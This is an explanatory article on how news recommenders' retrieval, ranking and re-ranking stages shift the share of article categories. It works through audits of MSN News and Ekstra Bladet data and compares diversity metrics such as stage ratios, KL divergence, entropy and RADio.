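# How news recommenders change the mix of article categories, from candidate retrieval to re-ranking

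## How a news recommender selects articles

A news recommender is software that chooses which articles a news site or app shows to each reader, and in what order. The first ones date from the mid-1990s. Today they run the feeds of aggregators such as Google News and Microsoft's MSN News, which collect articles from many publishers. They also run a growing part of the front page at some newspapers. Recommenders are useful because a large site publishes more in a day than anyone could read, and different readers would open different articles.

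The software selects articles in several steps. Each step discards or reorders articles, so each can change how much of the final list is politics, sport, finance or lifestyle. A category's share is the fraction of a set or list of articles that belongs to it. If sport makes up one-third of what a site publishes, the site can show its readers half or twice that share without anyone deciding that it should.

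### One request, step by step

*Personalized News Recommendation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, describes what usually happens when a reader opens a news app. The platform retrieves a small set of candidates from its pool of published news, ranks them against the interests it has inferred for this reader and displays the top few. It then records what the reader does with them and updates the reader's profile for the next visit.

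A news recommender first narrows the pool of articles through candidate retrieval, which engineers also call recall or candidate generation. Scoring takes a lot of computation and the page has to load quickly, so this step uses a faster filter, such as an age limit, a rough match with the reader's past topics, or a list that editors made by hand. Most systems use one model for retrieval and another for ranking, according to *Two Birds with One Stone* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021). The ranker scores only the articles that retrieval keeps, so retrieval can exclude an article that the ranker would have scored highly.

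News recommenders choose from relatively few articles. *Enhancing Diversity in News Recommendations Increases Click-Through Rates* (Verachtert, Falk and Bauer, 2026) describes the Dutch site NU.nl, where only articles from the previous 24 hours are eligible. The system selects lists of 5 or 20 from the 150 to 300 articles available at any given time. By contrast, *RecFlow* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that successive stages at the short-video company Kuaishou output 8,000, 3,000, 500, 120, 10 and finally 6 videos. Category shares fluctuate more in short lists. In a list of five, replacing one football report with a budget story lowers sport's share by 20 percentage points, so a share is not very informative until it is averaged over many lists.

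Ranking comes next. The ranker gives every candidate a score, usually the predicted chance that this reader will click on it, and sorts by score. Some publishers mix in other ingredients. Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues (2025), in *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services*, give the formula that the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten tested on its subscribers, in which each ingredient runs from 0 to 100:

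$$\text{score} = 0.40 \cdot \text{popularity} + 0.20 \cdot \text{recency} + 0.20 \cdot \text{performance} + 0.20 \cdot \text{personal relevance}$$

Popularity counts recent clicks. Recency combines the time of publication with a news value that journalists set when they publish. Performance is the article's click-through rate on the front page, meaning clicks divided by the number of times it was shown. Only personal relevance differs between readers, and it comes from the clicks of people with similar habits. For example, an article might have 80 for popularity, 60 for recency and 50 for performance. It gets a score of 72 for a reader whose personal relevance is 90, and 56 for a reader whose personal relevance is 10. With these weights, even such a large difference in personal relevance changes the score by only 16 points out of 100.

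A ranker of this kind scores each article separately, so if five reports on the same match all score well, all five go to the top. Re-ranking, the last stage, reorders or swaps items across the whole list to meet another goal, such as variety or a business rule. NU.nl's re-ranker builds a list of five from the ten best-scoring articles.

The list then appears on the page, often below articles that editors chose. Aftenposten's editors place the first four articles by hand and three or four more further down. They also decide which articles the software can choose from. The software fills the remaining places, up to 90% of the front page. On NU.nl's homepage, editors fill the first eight positions, and the main personalised list starts at position nine.

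Finally, the platform records which articles it showed the reader and which, if any, the reader clicked. This record is called an impression, and the models learn from it. Aftenposten retrains its personal-relevance model every three hours on the past 21 days of subscribers' clicks. The recommender's selections therefore affect its later training data. Li and colleagues point out that the stages after retrieval typically learn only from items that users saw. A category that is rarely shown therefore collects few clicks, regardless of how readers would have responded to it.

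### Why news differs from films and shopping

Most news recommenders work from the text of an article, often just the headline, because articles go out of date quickly. Wu, Qiao and colleagues (2020), in *MIND*, measured the time between each article's first and last appearance in the MSN News logs and found that more than 84.5% appeared for less than two days. The standard method on shopping and film sites is collaborative filtering, which recommends an item because people with a similar history chose it. This works for films, which stay in the catalogue for years, but a new article has no history, and by the time enough people have clicked on it, the news is old. Engineers call this the cold-start problem.

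Google News's 2007 system relied on collaborative filtering and, according to Holzleitner and colleagues, could not pick up new items fast enough. It also favoured popular articles, so it often recommended entertainment news to people who had never read any. Aftenposten still uses collaborative filtering for the personal-relevance term of its score. To limit these problems, it retrains often and bases 80% of the score on the other three terms.

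News sites also lack the star ratings that a film service can ask for, so they have to infer interest from clicks. A click shows that someone opened an article, but not that they read it or were glad they did. A newspaper also has editors with views about what the public ought to know, and a recommender running at scale takes over part of their job. *EB-NeRD* (Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues, 2024) describes the recommender's function as "deeply editorial".

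### Categories, and hard and soft news

A category is a topic label, such as "sports" or "finance", that editors or the publisher attach to an article. Categories are easy to use because they are already in the metadata, but they are arbitrary. NU.nl sorts everything into six main topics and 25 sub-sections, and one of the six, "Interact with us", holds games and questions for readers. The Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet has 32 categories, including one for auto-generated content. MSN News has 20. It separates movies, music, TV and entertainment, which together make up less than a tenth of its articles, but puts US news, world news and politics under the single label "news". Vrijenhoek (2023) found in *Do you MIND?* that politics makes up only 17% of the articles under that label. A rise in the share of "news" on MSN therefore does not necessarily mean a rise in politics, and percentages from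 two sites are comparable only if their labels are. Categories also don't indicate viewpoint, since two articles filed under politics can argue opposite positions.

Many studies group the labels into hard and soft news. Hard news covers foreign and domestic politics, the economy and finance. Soft news covers sport, celebrities, royal families, crime, scandals and service journalism. Vrijenhoek takes this definition from the communication scholar Carsten Reinemann and colleagues, and applies it to MSN by counting "news" and "finance" as hard and everything else as soft. This rule fits the definition only roughly, since it counts weather and health as soft and would count a crime report filed under "news" as hard, although the definition treats crime as soft.

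### Supply, exposure and consumption

Supply is what publishers put out, exposure is what a reader is shown, and consumption is what the reader opens. The category mix can differ at all three points. Exposure diversity is how varied the shown articles are, here mainly by category.

Exposure is the hardest to determine, because systems log different things. Aftenposten counts an article as exposed only if it was visible on the reader's screen. Other logs record only the list the system generated, not whether the reader scrolled down to it.

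Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, examines six months of logs from a mobile news app, covering 1,583 user profiles, 95,143 recommended items and 17,512 clicks. Clicked articles appeared in the same day's recommendation list 11.29% of the time, a little above the 9.13% expected by chance from a draw of the same dates' recommended articles. Many clicks came through other parts of the app, including headline modules, category tabs, search and notifications. It is therefore hard to judge a recommender by what its readers open, because the mix of clicks reflects the whole app and the reader's own browsing, and only partly the recommender.

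### The filter bubble claim

The best-known worry about personalised news is the filter bubble, the claim that a system which keeps selecting articles by a person's past behaviour narrows what that person sees. This supposedly happens through the loop described above. A reader clicks on a few football stories, the profile shifts towards football, the next list contains more football, and the reader can click only on what is listed. In their survey, Wu and colleagues similarly warn that ranking purely by relevance may keep returning articles like those a person has already clicked.

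NU.nl's editorial team feared that personalisation would show each reader fewer of the topics the site covers. At Aftenposten, whose stated purpose is to strengthen democracy and free speech, one concern was that readers would miss very recent or trending news that fell outside their habits. A newspaper that aims to inform the public fails at that aim if its front page omits an election for some readers, even if those readers are satisfied.

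The claim has no agreed definition, and Vrijenhoek notes that this has made it hard to prove or disprove. "Narrower" might refer to what a reader is shown or what they open, and to a single list or a year of reading. These are separate measurements and can give different results.

### Two public datasets and two rankers

Outside researchers rarely get access to a news site's logs, so most published work relies on a few public datasets. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek (2025), in *How public datasets constrain the development of diversity-aware news recommender systems*, found 171 papers from 2022 to 2024 that built and tested a news recommendation model. Of these papers, 57% used the MIND dataset.

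MIND, the Microsoft News Dataset, contains logs from MSN News between 12 October and 22 November 2019. Microsoft sampled one million users with at least five clicks in that period. The data cover about 15.8 million impressions and 161,013 English articles, each with a category that editors assigned by hand. Each impression records the articles displayed on the homepage, which of them the user clicked, and the user's earlier clicks. Researchers often call the displayed articles the "candidate list". MSN has not disclosed how it chose these articles.

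The EB-NeRD dataset comes from Ekstra Bladet, a Danish tabloid, and covers 27 April to 8 June 2023. It has about 1.1 million users, 125,541 articles and 38 million impressions. Its logs cover both the front page and article pages, and include reading time and scroll depth. Four categories (entertainment, news, crime and sport) make up 78% of the articles. Kruse and colleagues doubt that findings carry over between a single newspaper with its own newsroom, like Ekstra Bladet, and an aggregator, like the source of MIND.

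NRMS is a neural ranker that Wu, Wu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Neural News Recommendation with Multi-Head Self-Attention*. It turns each headline into a vector, a list of numbers that places headlines with related meanings near one another. The reader also becomes a vector, $u$, which is a weighted sum of the vectors of the articles that reader has clicked, with larger weights for the more telling ones. The score of a candidate with vector $r$ is the dot product $\hat{y} = u^{T} r$, which is high when the two point the same way. For training, the method takes one article that the reader clicked and $K$ articles from the same impression that the reader passed over ($K$ was 4 in the original experiments), and adjusts the model to raise

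$$p = \frac{\exp(\hat{y}^{+})}{\exp(\hat{y}^{+}) + \sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(\hat{y}^{-}_{j})}$$

where $\hat{y}^{+}$ is the score of the clicked article and the $\hat{y}^{-}_{j}$ are the scores of the others. Nothing in this objective refers to categories. Whatever category mix comes out is a by-product of predicting clicks.

LSTUR, introduced in *Neural News Recommendation with Long- and Short-term User Representations* (An, Wu and colleagues, 2019), trains and scores in the same way but builds its vectors differently. It keeps one vector for a reader's lasting interests, tied to their user ID, and computes a second from their recent clicks in the order they happened. A basketball fan who has just read about a film can thus get more articles on the film while the model still represents their interest in basketball. LSTUR also takes each article's topic and subtopic labels as input alongside the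 headline, so the publisher's categories can influence the score directly.

NRMS and LSTUR perform almost equally well on MIND. Their AUC, the chance that the model scores a clicked article above an unclicked one, is 67.76% for NRMS and 67.73% for LSTUR. On EB-NeRD, NRMS reached only 61.03%, slightly above the 59.70% from sorting articles by number of clicks and far below the 88.64% from the best model by the team that won a 2024 competition on the data. During the 2022 Danish election, Ekstra Bladet was running a recommender built on NRMS and trained on its own readers' clicks.

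## Measuring the category mix at each stage, with MSN News as the example

To find which stage of its recommender changes the category mix, a publisher has to measure the mix before and after each stage. Suppose finance makes up 6% of a site's articles but 3% of the lists its readers get. From those two figures, the publisher can't tell whether candidate retrieval dropped the finance articles, the ranker scored them low, or a re-ranking rule swapped them out.

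In 2023, Vrijenhoek carried out an audit of this kind on the MIND logs of MSN News. The short study covers a single day in 2019, but it follows the category mix through more of the process than most public work on news does. It also shows how much an audit's result can depend on the day chosen.

### The audit, step by step

An auditor first chooses a list of categories and gives each article one label from it, which must stay the same at every stage. The auditor also decides which labels to merge before seeing the results, because merging them afterwards can make a shift look larger or smaller.

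Next, the site logs the articles that enter and leave each stage: the articles eligible at that moment, the candidates, the ranked list, the re-ranked list and, if possible, what was visible on the screen. Outside researchers rarely have all of these. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (Hardy, Padó and colleagues, 2025) points out that most public news datasets start from a list that the site had already filtered. This problem is easier to avoid in experiments. *Informfully Recommenders* (Heitz, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes open-source software that writes the article pool, the candidate list and the recommendation list to separate files, so a researcher can inspect each one or restart the process from it.

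When category shares are computed, an article counts once in a catalogue but every time it appears in logged lists, so one recipe shown to 100,000 readers weighs as much in the logs as 100,000 different recipes shown to one reader each. For logged lists, the auditor has to choose between averaging the shares of individual lists and pooling the places in all of them, and pooling gives longer lists more weight.

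Finally, the auditor compares the shares. A category's stage ratio is its share after a stage divided by its share before it. If $s_k(c)$ is the share of category $c$ after stage $k$, the ratio is

$$r_k(c) = \frac{s_k(c)}{s_{k-1}(c)}$$

A ratio above 1 means that the stage enlarges the category. Each stage's output is the next stage's input, so the intermediate shares cancel and the ratios multiply:

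$$\frac{s_n(c)}{s_0(c)} = r_1(c) \cdot r_2(c) \cdots r_n(c)$$

where $s_0(c)$ is the share among the eligible articles. A category that doubles in retrieval and halves in ranking ends up where it started. Someone who compared only the eligible articles with the final list would conclude that nothing had happened to it.

If a stage keeps a fraction $f$ of all articles and a fraction $f_c$ of those in category $c$, the ratio can also be written as $r(c) = f_c / f$. Engineers at the image-sharing site Pinterest look for bottlenecks with the same two quantities, but they track newly uploaded content instead of topics. In *PinEqualizer*, Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026) log the share of new content that enters each stage and the probability that it survives into the stage's top results. On the page of related images, retrieval returned new content about as readily as old, but ranking put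 most of it below the cut-off. In search, the loss began at retrieval. To check whether there was relevant new content to retrieve, the engineers retrieved far more new content than usual for a sample of queries, ran their relevance model on the results, and found plenty that was relevant. A news auditor can run the same check on a category that seems to disappear in retrieval.

Stage ratios are unreliable for small categories. If a category goes from 0.8% to 2.9%, its ratio is 3.6, but the rounding of 0.8% alone means the true ratio could be anywhere from 3.4 to 3.9. Large categories have less room to grow, so one that starts at 31% can't have a ratio above 3.2. Shares also have to add up to 100%, so when one category's share grows, the others shrink even if the stage treats them all alike. An audit should therefore print the shares next to the ratios.

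Shares and ratios don't show what caused a change in the category mix. *FunnelAudit* (2026) describes a stricter test for systems that run several retrieval methods, or routes, side by side. The auditor switches off one route, or bypasses the rule that sets each route's quota, then rebuilds the candidate set and reruns the ranker on it. The change in the final list is the effect of that route or rule. The test requires access to the running system, or a good copy of it, which outside researchers rarely have.

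### One day on MSN News

Vrijenhoek used the validation set of MIND, which contains 376,471 impressions from 15 November 2019. The candidate lists had 37 articles on average. Vrijenhoek ran NRMS and LSTUR from Microsoft's published code, used each to rank every candidate list, and kept the top 8 articles. The table gives the percentage shares of some of the 14 main categories. Hard news combines the "news" and "finance" categories.

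| Category | Catalogue | Candidates | NRMS top 8 | LSTUR top 8 | Clicks | Reading history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 30.5 | 23.3 | 22.4 | 21.5 | 23.5 | 27.9 |
| Sport | 31.4 | 16.3 | 20.7 | 20.9 | 24.5 | 14.2 |
| Finance | 5.8 | 6.9 | 2.9 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| Lifestyle | 4.4 | 17.1 | 18.5 | 17.4 | 17.8 | 10.5 |
| Food and drink | 4.3 | 6.8 | 7.7 | 7.8 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| Music | 1.3 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
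| Hard news | 36.3 | 30.2 | 25.3 | 26.1 | 26.9 | 34.8 |

The category mix changes most between the catalogue and the candidates. Lifestyle's share nearly quadruples (a stage ratio of 3.9), and sport's falls by about half (0.52). NRMS then raises lifestyle's share slightly (1.08) and sport's by more (1.27), leaving sport at 0.66 of its catalogue share.

Finance's share of articles rose at the candidate stage, with a ratio of 1.19, then fell in NRMS's ranking, with a ratio of 0.42. Its final share was therefore half its share of the catalogue. Someone who compared only the catalogue and the final lists might try to fix retrieval, although the ranker caused the whole loss. LSTUR cut finance less, with a ratio of 0.67. Hard news as a whole shrank by about the same proportion in both steps, with ratios of 0.83 at the candidate stage and 0.84 in NRMS's ranking.

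The two rankers often order articles differently. Their rank-biased overlap, a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list and is 1 for identical orderings, is 0.61. Yet each category's share of the top 8 differs by less than two percentage points between the rankers, so two systems can recommend different articles and have almost the same effect on the mix.

Vrijenhoek expected the rankers' lists to reproduce the category mix of readers' histories, because both rankers model a reader from past clicks, but found that the lists were closer to the mix of that day's clicks. About 7% of the places in NRMS's top 8 would have to change category to match the clicks, and about 20% to match the reading histories. For LSTUR, the figures are 7% and 18%. This result is expected of rankers trained to predict clicks, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because readers could click only on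 the candidates. The click mix therefore resembles the candidate mix to begin with, and the rankers' lists are nearly as close to the candidates (9% for NRMS and 7% for LSTUR) as to the clicks.

### Measures for a whole mix

A table of ratios for 14 categories at several stages is long, and researchers usually want one number per list. Each common measure omits some information about the category mix.

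KL divergence measures how far a list is from a reference mix. If $P$ is the reference and $Q$ is the list,

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{c} P(c) \ln \frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}$$

It is zero when the two are equal. With the natural logarithm, the unit is called a nat. Taking the catalogue's split between hard and soft news as the reference, the candidates on MSN score

$$0.363 \ln \frac{0.363}{0.302} + 0.637 \ln \frac{0.637}{0.698} \approx 0.0085$$

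and NRMS's top 8 scores about 0.030. So the split moves further from the catalogue at each stage. The number has no direction, however. A list with 48.5% hard news would also score 0.030, and an editor would see that as the opposite result. KL divergence also depends on which mix is the reference: with the two swapped, NRMS's score is 0.028. Unlike stage ratios, the scores for successive stages don't combine. The divergence from the candidates to NRMS's list is 0.006, and adding that to 0.0085 gives only half of 0.030.

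Short lists cause another problem. If a list of eight contains no weather report and the reference mix does include weather, the formula divides by zero. The usual repair is to blend a tiny fraction of the reference mix into the list's own. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024), in *RADio*, prefer the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which avoids the problem by comparing both mixes with their average, $M = (P+Q)/2$:

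$$D_{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, M)$$

With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen–Shannon divergence lies between 0 and 1, and it is the same whichever of the two distributions comes first. The comparison uses its square root, which behaves like an ordinary distance.

Entropy needs no reference mix. It measures how evenly a list spreads over the categories:

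$$H(Q) = -\sum_{c} Q(c) \ln Q(c)$$

Entropy is zero when every article is in one category and highest when all categories are equally common. The effective number of categories, $1 / \sum_c Q(c)^2$, is a related measure that is easier to interpret, and Park uses it in the audit of a mobile news app. On MSN, entropy rises from 1.98 nats in the catalogue to 2.31 in the candidates, then falls to 2.22 in NRMS's top 8. The effective number of categories rises from 4.8 to 7.7, then falls to 6.9. By either measure, NRMS's output is more varied than the catalogue, but the share of hard news has fallen by 11 percentage points. Entropy doesn't depend on which categories are large, so it doesn't reflect that loss.

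These figures describe all readers' lists pooled together. If half the readers got only sport and the other half only news, the pooled mix would look balanced even though each list contained a single category. An auditor who cares about individual readers has to compute entropy separately for each list and account for its length. Eight articles cover fewer categories than 37 even when picked at random, so a ranker's eight should be compared with random draws of eight from the same candidates. Park made this kind of correction when comparing readers' clicks with the app's recommendations, by repeatedly cutting each reader's recommendations down to the number of articles that reader had clicked. The gap in diversity shrank, but clicks were still more concentrated. Among the 251 readers with enough data, the sum of squared category shares was 0.082 higher for clicks than for recommendations.

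Intra-list similarity is the average similarity between pairs of articles in one list of $n$ articles:

$$ILS = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \text{sim}(i, j)$$

If similarity is 1 for two articles in the same category and 0 otherwise, intra-list similarity is the fraction of pairs that share a category. A list of five with three sports articles, one on finance and one on travel has ten pairs, of which three match, so it scores 0.3. Many studies instead report intra-list diversity, which is 1 minus this score. Most also compare the articles' text rather than their categories, so the results depend heavily on how the text is represented. Vrijenhoek and colleagues compared articles by the words they had in common and found diversity scores between 0.98 and 0.99 for all four neural rankers they tested, too close to distinguish the rankers.

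Even a measure with more spread can miss large differences in topic. *RecSys Challenge 2024* (Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a competition in which teams ranked articles using Ekstra Bladet's data. Two of the top five teams had almost the same intra-list diversity, 0.77 and 0.76, but one team's lists contained 42% news and no auto-generated content, while the other's contained 28% news and 50% auto-generated content.

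Calibration compares the category mix of a reader's list with that of the reader's own history. *RADio* measures it as a divergence, so lower scores mean a closer match, while Hardy and colleagues reverse the scale. The scores are hard to interpret on their own because ten articles can't reproduce a mix of many categories. On *RADio*'s scale from 0 to 1, NRMS scored 0.57 and LSTUR 0.58, compared with 0.66 for random lists. Readers with longer histories had lower divergences. Calibration takes the history as given, so a list of only football articles is a perfect match for someone who has read only about football.

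Fragmentation is the average divergence between different readers' lists. Vrijenhoek and colleagues compute it on news stories (groups of articles about the same event) and sample pairs of readers at random because comparing every pair would take too long. The same formula works for categories. Fragmentation is then low when all readers get the same mix of categories, even if that mix is narrow.

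These measures capture different things, so they often rank systems differently. In the lists of 20 that Heitz and colleagues generated on MIND, LSTUR gave readers less fragmented lists than NRMS did (0.50 against 0.71), but also less varied ones, with an intra-list diversity by category of 0.62 against 0.76. A claim that one recommender is "more diverse" than another therefore means little without the name of the measure.

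### Counting by position

All the shares above count the first and eighth articles equally, but readers are more likely to see the first. On MSN, NRMS put a news article first in 28% of lists, although news was 23% of the candidates and 22% of its top 8. Food and drink came first 15% of the time, double its share of the candidates. NRMS filled about 83% of first places from four categories (news, sport, lifestyle, and food and drink), and LSTUR filled about 74% from its four most frequent ones. Vrijenhoek concluded that NRMS tends to recommend news either at the very top or not at all.

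The standard way to account for this is to give each place a weight that falls with its rank. If the article at rank $i$ has weight $w_i$, the weighted share of category $c$ is

$$Q^{*}(c) = \frac{\sum_{i \in c} w_i}{\sum_{i} w_i}$$

Vrijenhoek and colleagues set $w_i = 1/i$, so the second article counts half as much as the first and the tenth a tenth as much. In a list of five with one news article, the unweighted share of news is 20% wherever that article appears. The weighted share is 44% if the news article comes first and 9% if it comes last. A common alternative, $w_i = 1/\log_2(i+1)$, falls more slowly and gives 34% for first place and 13% for last. Vrijenhoek and colleagues chose the steeper discount because readers of a news site open only a small fraction of its articles.

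Weighting articles by rank can change whether a ranker appears to increase or reduce a category's share. On MSN, news makes up 23% of the candidates and 22% of NRMS's top ten, a slight decrease. If each article is weighted by $1/i$, where $i$ is its position in the top ten, the share of news in the top ten is about 24%, a slight increase over the candidates.

*RADio*, short for rank-aware divergence metrics, combines these weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence in five metrics. Each compares a weighted distribution from the reader's list with the same kind of distribution from some context. Calibration uses the reader's history as the context, with recent articles weighted more heavily, and fragmentation uses another reader's list. The other three compare the list with the available articles by emotional tone, the political actors mentioned and the presence of people from minority groups,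 so they don't apply to an audit of categories.

For such an audit, the context can be the output of the previous stage. If the stage being audited is a ranker and the auditor looks at the whole list, the auditor needs position weights, because a ranker only reorders its input and the unweighted divergence is therefore zero. The weights are an assumption about where people look. On a page with several columns, or one where editors fill the first eight places, as they do at NU.nl, the top of the recommender's list isn't the top of the page. A site that records which articles were visible on the screen can use those records instead of a formula to set the weights.

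### Testing the MSN result

The catalogue in MIND covers several weeks, but the impressions Vrijenhoek analysed cover only one day, 15 November. Most articles stay on MSN for less than two days, so much of the catalogue was no longer available that day. If publishers put out a lot of lifestyle articles that day, the candidates would include a lot of them whatever the selection rule was.

In *RADio*, Vrijenhoek and colleagues checked this by repeating the count for the training part of MIND, which covers the six days before. The table shows the ratio of the candidates' share to the catalogue's share in each period. The figures for 15 November differ a little from those above because the later paper reports slightly different catalogue shares.

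| Category | 15 November | Previous six days |
|---|---|---|
| News | 0.77 | 1.03 |
| Finance | 1.15 | 1.66 |
| Hard news | 0.83 | 1.13 |
| Sport | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Lifestyle | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Food and drink | 1.4 | 0.95 |

Over the six days, the selection of candidates increased the share of hard news, from 36% of the catalogue to 41% of the candidates, but on 15 November it reduced the share to 30%. Vrijenhoek and colleagues attribute the differences between the two periods to the changing news agenda. Readers' behaviour changed too, with sport receiving 12.5% of clicks over the six days and 24.6% on the 15th. The finding that MSN's candidates contained less hard news than its catalogue therefore applies only to Friday 15 November. The increase in lifestyle and the reduction in sport appear in both periods and are better supported, though one week is still a small sample. The hundreds of thousands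 of impressions don't help much, because everyone who visited on the same day was choosing from the same news.

The rankers' results are harder to check in this way because both had trained on data from those six days. On that data, NRMS hardly changed the share of hard news (41% before, 39% after), and finance's ratio was 0.81, compared with 0.42 in the 2023 study. Finance fell in both periods, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

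NRMS's category mix also varies between studies. For its top five on 15 November, the 2023 study reports 23% news and the 2024 paper 19.8%, with the same model design and the same candidates. The most likely reason is that the researchers trained the model separately each time, and training rarely produces the same neural network twice. This gap of about three points is larger than the one-point difference between the share of news in the candidates and in NRMS's top 8, so the one-point difference isn't evidence that NRMS changes the share of news. Kruse and colleagues had the same limitation when they compared rankers on Ekstra Bladet's articles, and they recommend repeating each experiment with different random seeds.

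Another difficulty is that the candidates in Wu and colleagues' data are the articles MSN displayed on its homepage, chosen by an undisclosed rule that may have included MSN's own ranking and editors' decisions. The change in category mix from catalogue to candidates therefore reflects MSN's whole selection process in 2019, of which candidate retrieval was one part. The ranking step was an experiment in which NRMS and LSTUR re-sorted articles that readers had already been shown. No reader in the data saw the resulting top 8.

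The short candidate lists also make the rankers look more neutral than they are. A quarter of the impressions had ten candidates or fewer. When a list has eight or fewer, the top 8 is the whole list, so the ranker can't change its mix. These cases pull every ranking ratio towards 1.

The choice of categories matters at least as much as the choice of day. With only two groups, hard and soft, the KL divergence from the catalogue is 0.0085 nats for the candidates and 0.030 for NRMS's top 8, so most of the shift seems to come from ranking. With all 14 categories, the figures are about 0.22 and 0.24, so nearly all of the shift seems to come before ranking. The results differ because the biggest changes in the candidates were swaps within soft news, from sport to lifestyle, which don't affect the two-group mix. Merging categories can also hide the ranker's effect. From the candidates to NRMS's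 top 8, music grew by 30% and movies shrank by about a quarter, but the combined share of movies, music, TV and entertainment only went from 15.8% to 16.0%. Finer labels also change the calibration scores. When Vrijenhoek and colleagues replaced categories with subcategories, such as American football in place of sport, the average divergence from readers' histories rose from about 0.6 to about 0.8.

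The data and both rankers date from 2019. MSN News has changed its name and presumably its software since then, so the figures are weak evidence of what its readers get today.

### Audits since 2023

Later studies cover parts of the process. Kruse and colleagues describe a competition that tested ranking without a retrieval step, since every team ranked the same 250 newly published articles. The organisers counted the categories in each team's top five. News made up 16% of the pool, 41.6% of the winning team's lists and 4.2% of the runner-up's. The ratio of news's share of the lists to its share of the pool was therefore 2.6 for the winner and 0.26 for the runner-up, although the two systems were nearly equal in accuracy.

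Hardy and colleagues treat MIND's logged lists as the output of MSN's retrieval and compare them with lists drawn at random from all the articles in the same part of the dataset. MSN's lists matched readers' histories by category no better than the random lists did, scoring 0.433 against 0.438, where a higher score means a closer match. They report summary measures like this one but not the share of each category, so we can't tell from their results which topics MSN's selection favoured.

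The Pinterest audit covers every stage of a live system, but it concerns new and old images rather than article categories. No public audit appears to track category shares on a live news site from the eligible articles to the reader's screen. Most of what researchers know about each stage comes from studies of that stage alone.

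## What candidate retrieval does to the category mix

The mix of MSN News's 14 main categories changed most before ranking, when articles were selected by a method that MSN hasn't disclosed. Other sites have described their selection methods, which include limits on article age, popularity lists, quotas for each section, editors' exclusions and searches for articles similar to those a reader has clicked. All of these can change the category mix, though most don't use category labels.

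### Age limits

An age limit removes every article older than a set number of hours, so it favours the categories with the most articles published inside that window. For example, a site might publish 100 articles each weekday, 20 of them on sport, and 60 on each day of the weekend, 30 of them on sport. At the end of Sunday, a 24-hour limit leaves a pool that is 50% sport, while a seven-day limit leaves one that is 26% sport. By Thursday evening, the 24-hour pool is 20% sport.

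Articles also go out of date at different speeds. A match report is old the next day, but a feature about sleep may be worth reading for a week. On that Sunday, the 24-hour limit removes 27 of the week's 29 features, although readers might still enjoy most of them. The seven-day limit keeps the features, but it also keeps 130 sports articles from earlier days, so the ranker has to rank the stale ones lower.

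NU.nl uses a 24-hour age limit. The social network X applies a 48-hour limit to every candidate for its main feed, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026). X's code also has a separate source, with its own index, for "evergreen" videos, which don't become dated. A news site could keep its feature articles available in the same way, as long as its age limit exempts them.

### Popularity lists and editors' exclusions

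A popularity list takes the articles with the most clicks in a recent period. The most detailed figures on how such a list changes the category mix come from Ekstra Bladet. *ZoRRO* (Kruse, Tofteskov and colleagues, 2026) reports the mix in two candidate pools from the site. One holds the 250 most recent articles from a test period in 2023. The other holds the 250 most popular recent articles, and the site kept updating it during an experiment from 12 to 18 November 2024. In that experiment, 10% of readers got just the five most popular articles. The table gives percentage shares, and its second column is the first recalculated without auto-generated articles.

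| Category | 250 newest, 2023 | Same, without auto-generated | 250 most popular, 2024 | Top 5 by popularity, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 16.0 | 25.8 | 23.7 | 47.7 |
| Sport | 16.8 | 27.1 | 44.2 | 12.0 |
| Entertainment | 8.4 | 13.5 | 15.7 | 22.1 |
| Crime | 9.6 | 15.5 | 7.2 | 6.1 |
| Personal finance | 3.6 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 0.3 |
| Auto-generated | 38.0 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Miscellaneous | 7.2 | 11.6 | 3.6 | 11.8 |

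Sport's share is 17% in the first pool and 44% in the second. Part of that gap arises because auto-generated articles fill 38% of the first pool and none of the second. Removing them multiplies every other category's share by 1.61, which takes sport to 27%. Popularity may account for the rest, but the two pools are more than a year apart, and a week of important matches would also raise sport's share. Kruse and colleagues don't report what the site published in November 2024, so sport's stage ratio is unknown.

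The length of a popularity list also matters (last column). Sport made up 44% of the 250 popular articles but only 12% of the top five places, while news rose from 24% to 48%. This pattern isn't stable, because two of the five most popular articles in the 2023 data were about sport. Popularity therefore doesn't favour the same category everywhere, and it also depends on which articles the site puts at the top of its front page.

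Editors and publishers also exclude articles for other reasons. Holzleitner and colleagues mention rules against content that is too old, too niche or confined to a few sections. A rule against niche articles affects small categories most, even if it doesn't name them. Unless the system logs the candidate pool before and after applying such a rule, the exclusion looks like a preference for the remaining articles.

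### Quotas

Many systems retrieve candidates by several routes and give each route a fixed number of places. If route $i$ supplies $n_i$ of the $n$ candidates, and category $c$ makes up a share $s_i(c)$ of what it supplies, the category's share of the whole set is

$$s(c) = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{n} \, s_i(c)$$

as long as the routes don't return the same articles. For example, 60 articles from a popularity list that is 44% sport and 40 from a route that is 10% sport give a candidate set that is 30% sport. Changing the number of places per route changes the category mix even if every route works exactly as before.

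Quotas by section have a stronger effect. If a site has ten sections and takes ten articles from each, every section gets 10% of the candidates, however many articles it publishes. A sports section that publishes 31% of the articles would fall to 10% of the candidates, and a food section that publishes 4% would rise to 10%. Quotas could be one cause of a similar levelling that Vrijenhoek noticed in MSN's candidates. Vrijenhoek considered this unsurprising, since a ranker needs a wide range of articles to choose from.

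### Searching with one vector per reader

The methods described so far can give every reader the same candidates. Personalised retrieval usually relies on embeddings, which are vectors like those NRMS builds. The usual design, called a two-tower model, has one network that turns articles into vectors and another that turns a reader's history into a vector in the same space. The site computes and indexes the article vectors in advance. When a reader arrives, the system computes the reader's vector and retrieves the articles closest to it. Large sites use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which finds most of the closest articles without checking them all. A site like NU.nl, with a few hundred eligible articles, can check every one.

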